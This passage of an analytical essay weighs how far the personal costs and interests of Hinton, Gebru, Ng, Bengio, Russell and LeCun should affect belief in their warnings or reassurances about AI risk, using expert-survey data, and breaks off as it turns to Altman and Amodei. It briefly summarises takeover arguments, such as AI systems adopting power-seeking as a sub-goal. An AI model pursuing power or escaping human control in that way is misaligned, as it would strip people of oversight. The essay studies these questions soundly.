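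The praise also made it less risky for Hinton to speak. Lazarus (2023) reported in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton credited Google with holding back its chatbots for years and blamed OpenAI and its backer Microsoft for forcing Google to release them. People at Google had little reason to resent that. His claim that AI might wipe out humanity was riskier, since it could alarm the customers and regulators of every AI company, including Google. A listener who followed the Supreme Court's approach in *Williamson* would weigh the two claims separately.

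Google does not appear to have stopped Hinton from speaking. He told Lazarus that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. He gave a fuller account in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and that he could have talked about the subject as an employee. But he said it would have felt wrong to say things that damaged the company, even if he could have got away with it.

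He also said on the podcast that he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. He was making more mistakes when he programmed, and he chose the exact date so that he could speak freely at an *MIT Technology Review* conference. He told Nikkei that he had talked to his boss about his age and the threat from AI. *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (Storyboard18, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". Five months later, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quoted him as saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway".

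These accounts contradict his 2023 statements less than they seem to. Hinton told the BBC at the time that he was 75 and it was time to retire, and he mentioned his age first when he gave Lazarus his reasons. The headlines focused on the other reason. The later version is also easy to believe because it goes against his interest. Hinton damaged a useful reputation for sacrifice by explaining how little he had sacrificed.

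### What leaving cost Hinton

The personal cost of a warning is what the speaker can expect to lose by giving it instead of keeping quiet. If Hinton was going to retire at 75 anyway, the warning cost him no salary. If he would otherwise have stayed on, he gave up a few more years of pay from a job that, according to CNN, was part-time.

Hinton could afford to leave Google. In 2013, Google had bought DNNresearch, a company he founded with two of his students, for $44 million. He said on *The Diary of a CEO* that he had sold himself to a big company because his son with learning difficulties would need several million dollars to be secure for life, and an academic could not earn that much. When asked in the same interview what he would tell his children to do about AI taking jobs, he said they had enough money because he had worked for Google for ten years. He also said he could speak more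 openly than people still in the industry because he was older and unemployed.

Hinton kept some financial ties to AI. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), he had invested in Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in the same report that fears of an extinction-level event were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Gomez evidently did not think such talk was good for business, so if the investment influenced Hinton at all, it probably gave him a small reason to keep quiet.

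Financially, then, Hinton was close to an independent speaker. That hardly weakens his warning, because in the earlier worked example a speaker with nothing at stake was almost as credible as one who made a sacrifice. People who believed the myth were wrong about what Hinton gave up, but they may not have given his warning much more weight than it deserved.

Hinton's warnings also put his reputation at risk. A scientist who says his life's work may turn out to be a disaster invites colleagues to call him an alarmist and makes his achievements look worse. Hinton had to abandon a position he had taken in public, too. In a 2021 speech quoted by CNN, he told graduates in Mumbai that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off".

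Hinton conceded less about his life's work than the headlines implied. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* summarised the *New York Times* interview by saying that a part of him regretted it. That same week he told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets, because working on AI had been a wise decision given what people knew at the time. He later told Zhao that he felt no guilty regret, by which he meant regret for doing something he knew was wrong. He also thought that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him. A scientist who warns that his invention will outgrow humanity also implies that the invention is important.

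Hinton's reputation suffered little. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the public still calls him the "godfather of AI". But he could not have counted on this in May 2023, and he could expect at least some ridicule from other researchers. The expected harm to his reputation was therefore probably greater than the financial cost, although nobody can put a figure on it.

### What Hinton warned of

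Hinton gives several reasons to worry about an AI takeover. Many copies of a digital system can learn different things at the same time and share them instantly, which people cannot do. People will let such systems set their own sub-goals because that makes the systems more useful, and a system is likely to adopt gaining power as a sub-goal because power helps with almost any goal. Hinton also knows of hardly any cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. Royle (2023) quotes him asking people to imagine something as far above them in intelligence as they are above a frog.

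Hinton's warnings do not depend on secrets. He said that his work at Google had shaped his views, in particular a language model called PaLM that could explain why a joke was funny, but he did not accuse the company of hiding anything. When he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle", as Korn reported, a commentator in West Hawaii Today (2023) objected that a real whistleblower would reveal what was happening behind Google's doors. The objection to the term is fair. Because Hinton revealed no secrets, his sincerity matters mostly to people who cannot assess his argument for themselves.

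Even readers who trust Hinton should not take his numbers too seriously. In 2023, when Lazarus pressed him on the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, he cited a rule that someone who knows very little about two possibilities should give each 50%. In 2025 he put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and said that this was "just gut". Both answers sound honest, but a speaker's honesty can add little when the speaker does not know the answer.

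Powerful people still listened to Hinton. After he resigned, Elon Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders and the White House all contacted him to discuss the risks of AI, according to The Decoder (2023). Matt Clifford, who chaired a British government research agency, told the BBC that Hinton's announcement underlined how fast AI was advancing. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns.

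### Gebru and the paper on language models

Gebru's paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, dealt with harms that were already visible. She and her co-authors argued that language models repeat patterns in their training text much as a parrot repeats words, without understanding them. Because companies collected that text from the internet, racist and sexist views were overrepresented in it, and the models learned them. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) adds that the paper criticised the models' heavy energy use and called on the industry to slow down. The criticism was awkward for Google, which used a language model in its search engine.

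Gebru did not expect to lose her job over the paper. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that she thought it fairly unobjectionable. Dean had encouraged her to consider the models' possible downsides, and the paper had passed Google's internal review. But in late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several members of her team. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections from a document he had been told not to give her. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply.

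The following Tuesday, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later research. She said she would otherwise leave after making arrangements for her team. In the other, to a mailing list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not meet the conditions and that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed, partly because of the second email. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

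Which description is right matters to anyone judging what she chose to risk. Writing the paper was part of her job at Google, so it was not much of a warning against her own interest. When she sent the emails, she knowingly risked her job. But her condition concerned how Google reviewed research, so that risk is good evidence that she sincerely objected to Google's conduct and much weaker evidence about language models. She told MIT Technology Review that she had thought the company might make her miserable enough to leave, but had not expected it to cut her off so abruptly.

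Gebru lost her post, her team of about a dozen people and, overnight, access to her work account. She learned of her departure from one of her direct reports. Google later dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her, accusing Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her email for notes on alleged discrimination. Gebru's career recovered. A year after leaving, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from large foundations, which made her much more independent of technology companies, but she could not have counted on this when she sent the emails.

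Dean told staff that the paper was not good enough and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Google later said they had ignored its safeguards against bias and its progress on energy efficiency. Gebru answered that the paper cited 128 works and that she had sought comments from people likely to disagree with it. Simonite found that many researchers who read the disputed draft thought it was not controversial or particularly remarkable. That makes Google's reaction look excessive, but it also suggests that experts did not need Gebru's dismissal to persuade them of the paper's claims.

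Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, wrote that Gebru's departure had raised questions about whether the company was trying to conceal ethical concerns about a key technology. But Google's attempt to have her paper withdrawn is only weak evidence that the paper's claims were correct, because a company has reason to discourage damaging criticism whether or not it is true.

Kahn (2020) reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru within two days. By 15 December the count had passed 2,600 at Google and 4,300 elsewhere, according to MIT Technology Review. The Google employees took a small risk by signing, which worried Gebru. The signatories objected to her treatment, which the letter called "unprecedented research censorship", but their signatures are little evidence of whether they agreed with the paper.

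The paper was also well received, at least among specialists. Rumman Chowdhury, who directed work on machine learning ethics at Twitter, told TIME that it was "essentially canon" in her field. Gebru also argued to European lawmakers considering new AI rules that the companies' power should be curbed. Her audience was mainly researchers, technology workers and people who already followed regulation, while Hinton's also included people who had never read about AI.

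### "Real risks"

Some of Gebru's former colleagues resented the contrast. Meredith Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after helping organise protests against Project Maven, a contract to build image-recognition technology for American military drones. She says Google pushed her out, while the company says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others took "real risks at a much earlier stage of their careers". She said she did not remember him joining the protests or supporting the organisers once Google began to retaliate.

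Mitchell similarly told the Associated Press that she was upset Hinton had not used his powerful position at Google to speak out, especially after Gebru's departure. She said he was passing over harms already affecting people to worry about something further off. The Daily Dot found many people in technology making the same comparison online, often noting that those who had spoken up while still employed, and suffered for it, were women.

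Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, but he had already addressed Gebru's case when a CNN interviewer raised it. He said her concerns were rather different from his and not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over, and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that leaving first might be easier but was not more effective, because employees who act together can refuse to do the work. She also said present harms could seem less than existential to Hinton because he was rich and they did not threaten him.

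Whittaker said that Hinton took less risk than the people who spoke from inside Google, and his own remark about leaving before he spoke out supports her. He had made a personal sacrifice long before he joined Google when, according to Lazarus, he left a job in the United States over government funding of AI.

Hinton's silence in 2020 may not count against his warning in 2023, because he did not then believe that machines would take over soon and so was not hiding that belief. Gebru did not hold that belief either. Simonite quotes an essay from earlier in her career in which she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" among AI researchers, not about machines taking over the world. A colleague could reasonably conclude that Hinton had failed to support Gebru and still think that he sincerely feared a takeover in 2023.

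Whittaker's stronger point is that raising concerns works only if people can do it safely, and that senior figures who look away while others suffer retaliation help create an environment that punishes criticism. Gebru went further in a talk that Brown describes in *Ex-Google researcher*, saying that anyone who lasts at a big technology company may have lasted because they never challenged anything it cared about. If so, the silence of those who remain is even weaker evidence about the danger than the earlier calculation suggested, since dismissals had shown them that they could lose their jobs for speaking.

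Hinton and Gebru also gave conflicting accounts of Google when neither was still paid by the company. Hinton said it had acted responsibly, while Gebru accused it of censorship. They were mostly describing different things, since Hinton meant the release of chatbots and Gebru meant the treatment of researchers. Anger may have biased Gebru, and gratitude may have biased Hinton. Gebru's account is easier to check because it describes dated meetings, emails and instructions that Google could dispute one by one.

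### Andrew Ng and the companies' motives

In October 2023 Hinton's departure became an argument in another dispute, over the motives behind warnings of human extinction. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and taught at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which outsiders can use and adapt. Business Insider reported that he thought they hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would lead to strict regulation. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) interpreted his comments as an attack on the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

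Hinton replied that this did not apply to him, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat and it would be odd to do that to serve Google's interests.

Hinton's example refutes the idea that every warning of extinction comes from a company that wants to sell something, since one sincere speaker without a company salary is enough to do so. But Ng's accusation could also be true. In these reports he was talking about what large companies were doing, and companies can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. A company that wants strict rules would find a famous scientist who has left the industry more useful than its own chief executive, because legislators are less likely to suspect him.

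Hinton could have made a better argument from his experience. He had held back at Google because he thought talking about the danger would damage the company. If Google had wanted to frighten the public, it would have welcomed predictions of catastrophe from its most famous scientist, and he would have had no reason to hold back. But this argument shows only how Hinton saw Google's interests. The company had offered to let him work on safety as he liked, and it may have been less worried about his opinions than he assumed.

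Hinton's later accounts weaken the reply further. If he was retiring anyway, only the date he chose, and not the departure itself, is evidence that he wanted to speak. He says he chose it so that he could talk freely to journalists and at the conference. That still suggests sincerity, but choosing a retirement date is a much smaller step than giving up a career.

Ng had interests too. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) notes that he co-founded Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, which sell courses, and AI courses are presumably harder to sell to people who think AI will end in disaster. This does not make him wrong about the companies, but neither man's position settles the dispute. There was also little doubt about Hinton's expertise. After he resigned, DeepLearning.AI itself published *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, which called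 his thoughts on the risks "exceptionally well informed".

Ng and Hinton disagreed about what companies gain from fear of AI. Ng thought that they profited by exaggerating the danger. Hinton came to believe the opposite, and said in the interview reported by Storyboard18 that many people in big companies were playing the danger down in public. Both could be right about different companies or different years, because a company may welcome fear while lawmakers are deciding whom to license and regret it once they consider a ban.

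### Why the two cases cannot settle the question

Gebru lost more than Hinton did, but his warnings got a wider hearing, so audiences do not simply listen most to those who lost most. A warning can evidently reach a president's staff without a large sacrifice by the person giving it. Two cases cannot show whether seniority matters more than sacrifice, or whether the public prefers warnings about extinction to warnings about bias.

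Suppose that reception depends on only three things, and that their effects add up:

difference in reception = (effect of cost × difference in cost) + (effect of seniority × difference in seniority) + (effect of content × difference in content)

Comparing Gebru with Hinton cannot separate the three unknown effects, because many combinations of them would produce the same result. Her losses may have helped her credibility while Hinton's fame helped his more. Her losses may also have made no difference, or harmed her credibility by making her look like someone with a grievance.

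Comparing the two departures is harder still because they differed in many other ways. Gebru accused Google, while Hinton praised it. Gebru was a Black woman in a field with very few, and Whittaker thought people found it easier to ignore such critics than to ignore a man they called a godfather. In 2020 most people had never used a language model, whereas ChatGPT had been available for about five months when Hinton resigned. Their receptions are also hard to compare because Gebru received thousands of signatures of support from her profession, while Hinton received a call from the White House.

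Some of these differences are reasons to believe one speaker more than another, but they do not all favour Hinton. His seniority makes chance a smaller worry, because anyone following the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award would have seen two of them warn about an AI takeover and the third, LeCun, reject the idea. Gebru, however, was speaking about harms she had studied for years, while Hinton was forecasting something nobody has studied directly.

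Losing a job does not win over experts who think a claim is wrong. According to CNN, Google fired an engineer in July 2022 after he claimed that one of its unreleased systems had become sentient. Google said he had broken its employment and data-security rules. He lost his job, as Gebru did, but many AI researchers strongly rejected his claim, whereas thousands of people had rallied to her.

Hinton's statements before and after he resigned are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and that people needed to think hard about how to control it. Musk, Sanders and the White House approached him after he left. His message was similar both times, so the resignation probably helped. But by May he was describing the danger in stronger terms, and an open letter calling for a six-month pause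 in AI development had made the subject front-page news since the interview. A famous scientist's resignation is also news in itself, so it can bring a warning more attention without making anyone more inclined to believe it. Bengio offers a different comparison because he was as eminent as Hinton and shared his concerns but had never taken a job at a technology giant.

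## Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell: warnings from university scientists

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, are among the best-known people warning of catastrophe who had no job at a frontier AI company to give up. Tenure protects professors like them from being fired for unpopular opinions, and they can criticise Google or OpenAI without risking their salaries or breaking a contract.

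The professor in the earlier worked example was highly credible only because they would rarely warn without being convinced. A university post does not guarantee that, since professors compete for grants, donors and students, and most would like to be proved right. Few AI professors are completely separate from the industry, because companies hire their students and often pay professors for advice. Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI services to businesses until the software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020.

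A professor may also know less than company staff about the newest systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If they are right, professors will have less to report about these systems, even though they will still be free to speak. That matters for claims about what an unreleased model did in a test, but hardly for a general argument like Hinton's.

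### Bengio's change of mind

In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio described how he came to fear AI. He wrote that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He blamed motivated reasoning, saying he had believed whatever allowed him to carry on with work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to building powerful systems that nobody knew how to control.

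Bengio worked mainly for a university in those years, yet by his own account he was biased towards reassurance. An audience that asks only who pays a scientist would have missed this bias. It presumably affects other professors who enjoy their research, including some who now say the danger is small.

Bengio's admission that he ignored good arguments for years makes him look more honest, since a scientist gains little by admitting this. But someone who fooled himself once may do so again. Bengio writes that he could not bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. This fear, or guilt about his earlier research, could now bias him towards alarm. He attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT, which helps his credibility because other people saw it too and can judge whether it was a good reason to revise a forecast.

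The rest of the letter serves his interests more. Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He asks their staff to consider whether they want to be part of that race, and tells those who truly prioritise safety to leave. He then describes LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, meaning it will not scheme and will respect human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to this work, and he writes that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. He says that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

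So Bengio would like to recruit the people he urges to resign. He may be right that they should go, though employees disagree about this, but he is not a neutral adviser. The claim that LawZero's approach will work needs the most independent checking. Bengio says he is more optimistic than ever that people can keep control of AI, and governments are more likely to fund a project whose founder is confident. He has a stake both in the danger being serious and in his method being able to solve it. A listener can believe his account of his own mistakes and still want to see results from LawZero.

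### Official roles

The British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and then chose Bengio to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated advisers. Bengio also sits on a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General, and he briefed the Security Council the week before his letter appeared.

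Governments are unlikely to have let an employee of OpenAI or Google chair the report, which had to assess those companies' products, so independence was probably a condition of the job. But that doesn't explain why they chose Bengio over thousands of other professors. His fame as a pioneer of the field is a more likely reason.

The chair of such a report has to represent colleagues who disagree with him. The 2025 edition recorded wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control of AI, and it did not recommend policies. In his letter, Bengio speaks only for himself and calls for specific action. Readers who know him as the chair may wrongly give the letter some of the authority of a document that about 100 people wrote.

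### Russell before the Senate

Russell warned about AI before Bengio did. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and that if the objective left out something people care about, a sufficiently capable machine would pursue the objective in harmful ways. He proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

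On 25 July 2023, Russell testified with Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei before a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate. He told the senators that he had worked on AI for more than 40 years. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said that over the past decade he had studied how people could forever keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. He called for rules that would force companies to withdraw unsafe systems from the market. He also predicted that researchers would eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments could then make compulsory.

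In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, introduced Russell by his degrees, his Berkeley posts and his work's influence on European AI law, and Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI". He called all three witnesses, including Amodei, "true experts" and thanked them for "objective, fact-based views". He described Amodei's company by its goal of making AI helpful, honest and harmless. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, did raise the question of interests, pointing out that the biggest technology firms had invested in companies the hearing would discuss.

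Blumenthal emphasized Russell's expertise more than his independence. The press did much the same. FedScoop (2023), which covers technology in the American government, called him "a top AI researcher" and gave his university post. It also reported his point that no government agency could match the money going into AI systems. The Senate invited him back that December for a forum on "doomsday scenarios", and *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) drew partly on his July testimony. This suggests that a professor can get a hearing without having sacrificed anything, though Amodei, a chief executive, testified at the same July hearing. None of this shows that senators believed Russell more than Amodei.

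### Grants, donors and prior commitment

Critics can argue that both professors' work now depends on the danger being real. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave about $5.6 million to start the centre in 2016 and about $11 million more in 2021. Bengio's LawZero began with roughly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the charity of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. If the danger turned out to be small, these donors would have little reason to keep giving, Russell's book would look mistaken, and there would be no need to require the kind of AI he proposes.

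This objection is partly wrong. LawZero's money cannot have caused Bengio to change his mind, because he did so soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more than two years before the money came. Russell was a leading AI scientist, and much of the field had learned from his textbook, long before anyone funded his centre. Neither man needed the subject of catastrophe to have a career. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt had also all invested in Anthropic. A call for staff to leave frontier companies could hurt that investment, so at least in this letter Bengio was not repaying his donors by protecting their shares.

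Even when a scientist formed an opinion before receiving a grant, the grant may make that opinion harder to abandon. Bengio has hired staff and accepted public money on the understanding that advanced AI is dangerous, so he would find it more awkward to change his mind today than in 2023. Donors also choose whom to support, and they can pay for the centres, conferences and press officers of professors who are already worried. The public then hears from worried professors more often than their numbers justify, even though each professor is sincere.

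Russell published his book three years before ChatGPT, so he was not following a fashion. But someone who had heard his warning in 2019 learned little from hearing it again in 2023, because he would probably have repeated it whether AI had become somewhat more worrying or somewhat less. Bengio's 2023 warning was more informative about recent progress, because he had previously looked at the same field and not been alarmed.

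These interests are real but much smaller and less direct than those of a founder with shares in an AI company. Bengio writes that LawZero doesn't answer to shareholders, and he would still be one of the most cited scientists in the world if he shut it down. Both professors seem to be independent but not disinterested, and their most likely bias seems to be commitment to a cause.

### Yann LeCun and reassurance

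Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but thinks the danger from AI is negligible. Field (2025) cites him in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* as someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun argues that language models understand too little about the physical world to become a threat, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build in safeguards as they did with aircraft. He led AI research at Meta from 2013 while keeping a professorship at New York University, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence.

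His critics can reply that a Meta executive had a business reason to say that. Meta gave away models that anyone could download and modify, and strict safety rules would have threatened this practice more than almost any other. The critics have a point, because reassurance from someone whose employer benefits from it is weaker evidence than the same reassurance from a professor with no such employer.

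How much LeCun's job at Meta weakens his testimony depends on what he would have said if he had been afraid of AI. A frightened executive who wanted to protect his salary could have kept quiet, as most employees do. LeCun argued publicly for years with the people giving warnings, so he very probably means what he says. His job is a better reason to suspect him of bias than of dishonesty, and Bengio's confession shows that a scientist can acquire the same bias without working for Meta.

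LeCun's departure from Meta partly tested whether his opinion depended on the company's interests. If it did, it should have begun to shift once he left, and it has not. But his new company is developing an alternative to language models and needs investors to believe that language models are limited, so he still has a commercial reason to call them a dead end. Bengio is in a similar position, because he also leads an organisation that is building a different kind of AI from the frontier companies' main products, and he needs funders to believe that those products are dangerous.

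People seem to judge warnings and reassurances by different standards. In October 2023, while he was at Meta, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of corporate lobbying, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to those who wanted to ban open AI research. Some of those who dismiss LeCun because of his ties to Meta quote Amodei's warnings without mentioning Anthropic. No experiment has measured how common this is, but examining the motives only of people one disagrees with is a familiar inconsistency.

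A consistent rule can still treat reassurances and warnings differently in particular cases. It is usually clear that a company gains when its staff say its product is safe, while their warnings might help or hurt it. A legislator might also reasonably prepare for a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, but that decision is no reason to think the people who warn of it are more honest or better informed than LeCun.

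### Whether employers predict opinions

If money determined what AI scientists think, company and university scientists should answer surveys differently. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which asks authors at leading AI conferences and journals about the future of the field. The median respondent among the 2,778 people who replied in 2023 gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that the medians for respondents in industry and in academia were both at least 5%. Concern is therefore not limited to either group, but their estimates may still differ, since one median could be 5% and the other 10%.

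The next survey took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The summary does not compare researchers in industry with those in academia, so the 2023 medians remain the most useful figures from this series.

Some researchers object to the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the medians would be too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. These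 are good answers to the charge that the survey drew too many worried people, but they do not fully answer the complaint about framing, since someone who has hardly thought about extinction may write 5% simply because they were asked.

A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, few named an existential threat. Both results can be true, because a researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

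Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, and compared their answers by the type of work they do. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average rating for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
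|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and neither group was consistently more worried. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to think that AGI is far off or that people can always turn AI off. The groups are very small, though. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, so these columns probably represent seven and fourteen people. The 0.30 gap between academia and industry on whether the risks are overstated has a standard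 error of about 0.36, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be chance, even with only seven safety researchers. Most of the seven came from a Cambridge fellowship for people working on AI safety, and people seldom apply for one unless they are already worried. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas from safety research. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's worry about sub-goals. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. Safety researchers also have a personal stake, because their jobs depend on the problem being real.

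Where experts work predicts their opinions much better when the question is about the companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 American experts found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The full report from Pew Research Center (2025) adds that the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the university experts were not simply more distrustful of all institutions.

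Company staff may trust companies more because companies pay them, because they see careful work that outsiders do not, or because people who distrust companies avoid working for them. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It also covered private companies of every kind, few of which train frontier models, and its results represent only the people who replied.

Money may explain a similar split over training data. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25% of AI researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. Requiring permission would be expensive for the companies and would cost most professors much less.

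In interviews by Field and colleagues, university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would bring explosive growth by automating AI research, although 20 of the 25 people interviewed called such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks. Expectations of explosive growth help the value of AI shares, which might explain why company researchers were less sceptical. But company researchers also use the most advanced tools every day and may have better information. The difference could also come from who agreed to talk, since the sample was small and the interviewers found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

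### What agreement across employers is worth

In July 2026, 1,171 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. That November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The employees asked for less, since developing tools for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to using them. Their request would also bind every company, which threatens the value of their shares less than a halt by their own employer alone would.

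When professors and company staff both say that AI could be catastrophic, no single employer's interest can easily explain it. Neither group gains from the other's source of money, such as Anthropic's shares or a Berkeley grant. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole idea is a marketing campaign, but both groups could still be making the same mistake.

University and company scientists might share the same mistaken views because they learned from the same people. Bengio addressed his letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and many of those researchers now work at the companies he criticises. Professors and company scientists read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often move between universities and companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, points out that their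 expertise is in AI research. They have no special training in forecasting, so a habit of thought that misleads one of them about the future may mislead them all.

Agreement between two scientists is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose again that a scientist has a 0.6 probability of believing the danger is serious if it is, and 0.3 if it is not, and that a listener knows a professor and a company scientist both believe it. If they reached their views separately, the earlier formula gives a likelihood ratio of (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.3) = 4, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 31%. If both took the view from the same teacher, the second scientist's belief adds no evidence, so the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises only to 18%. If the listener thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.195, or about 2.5, and the estimate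 rises to 21%.

Adding more scientists does not necessarily help. If ten agree, and the listener initially thought they were equally likely to have shared one source or to have thought separately, the ratio falls back to about 2. Ten people who think separately would seldom be unanimous, so their unanimity suggests a common source.

AI scientists disagree about the risk of disaster, even when they share training. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher, and he and Bengio were later colleagues at Bell Labs. The three developed many of the same methods but disagree about whether those methods could lead to disaster. This makes it less likely that either view is just something the field teaches its members, but it also means that a listener cannot settle the question by deferring to the most eminent scientists.

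## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei: warnings from company founders

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have given much the same warning as Bengio and Russell. But they sell the technology they warn about, so their companies can gain or lose a great deal depending on whether customers, investors and legislators believe them. Critics accuse them of advertising, of distracting people from present harms, of seeking rules that would shut out competitors, and of not believing what they say. Critics often make these accusations together, but each implies different behavior from the founders.

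### What the founders said

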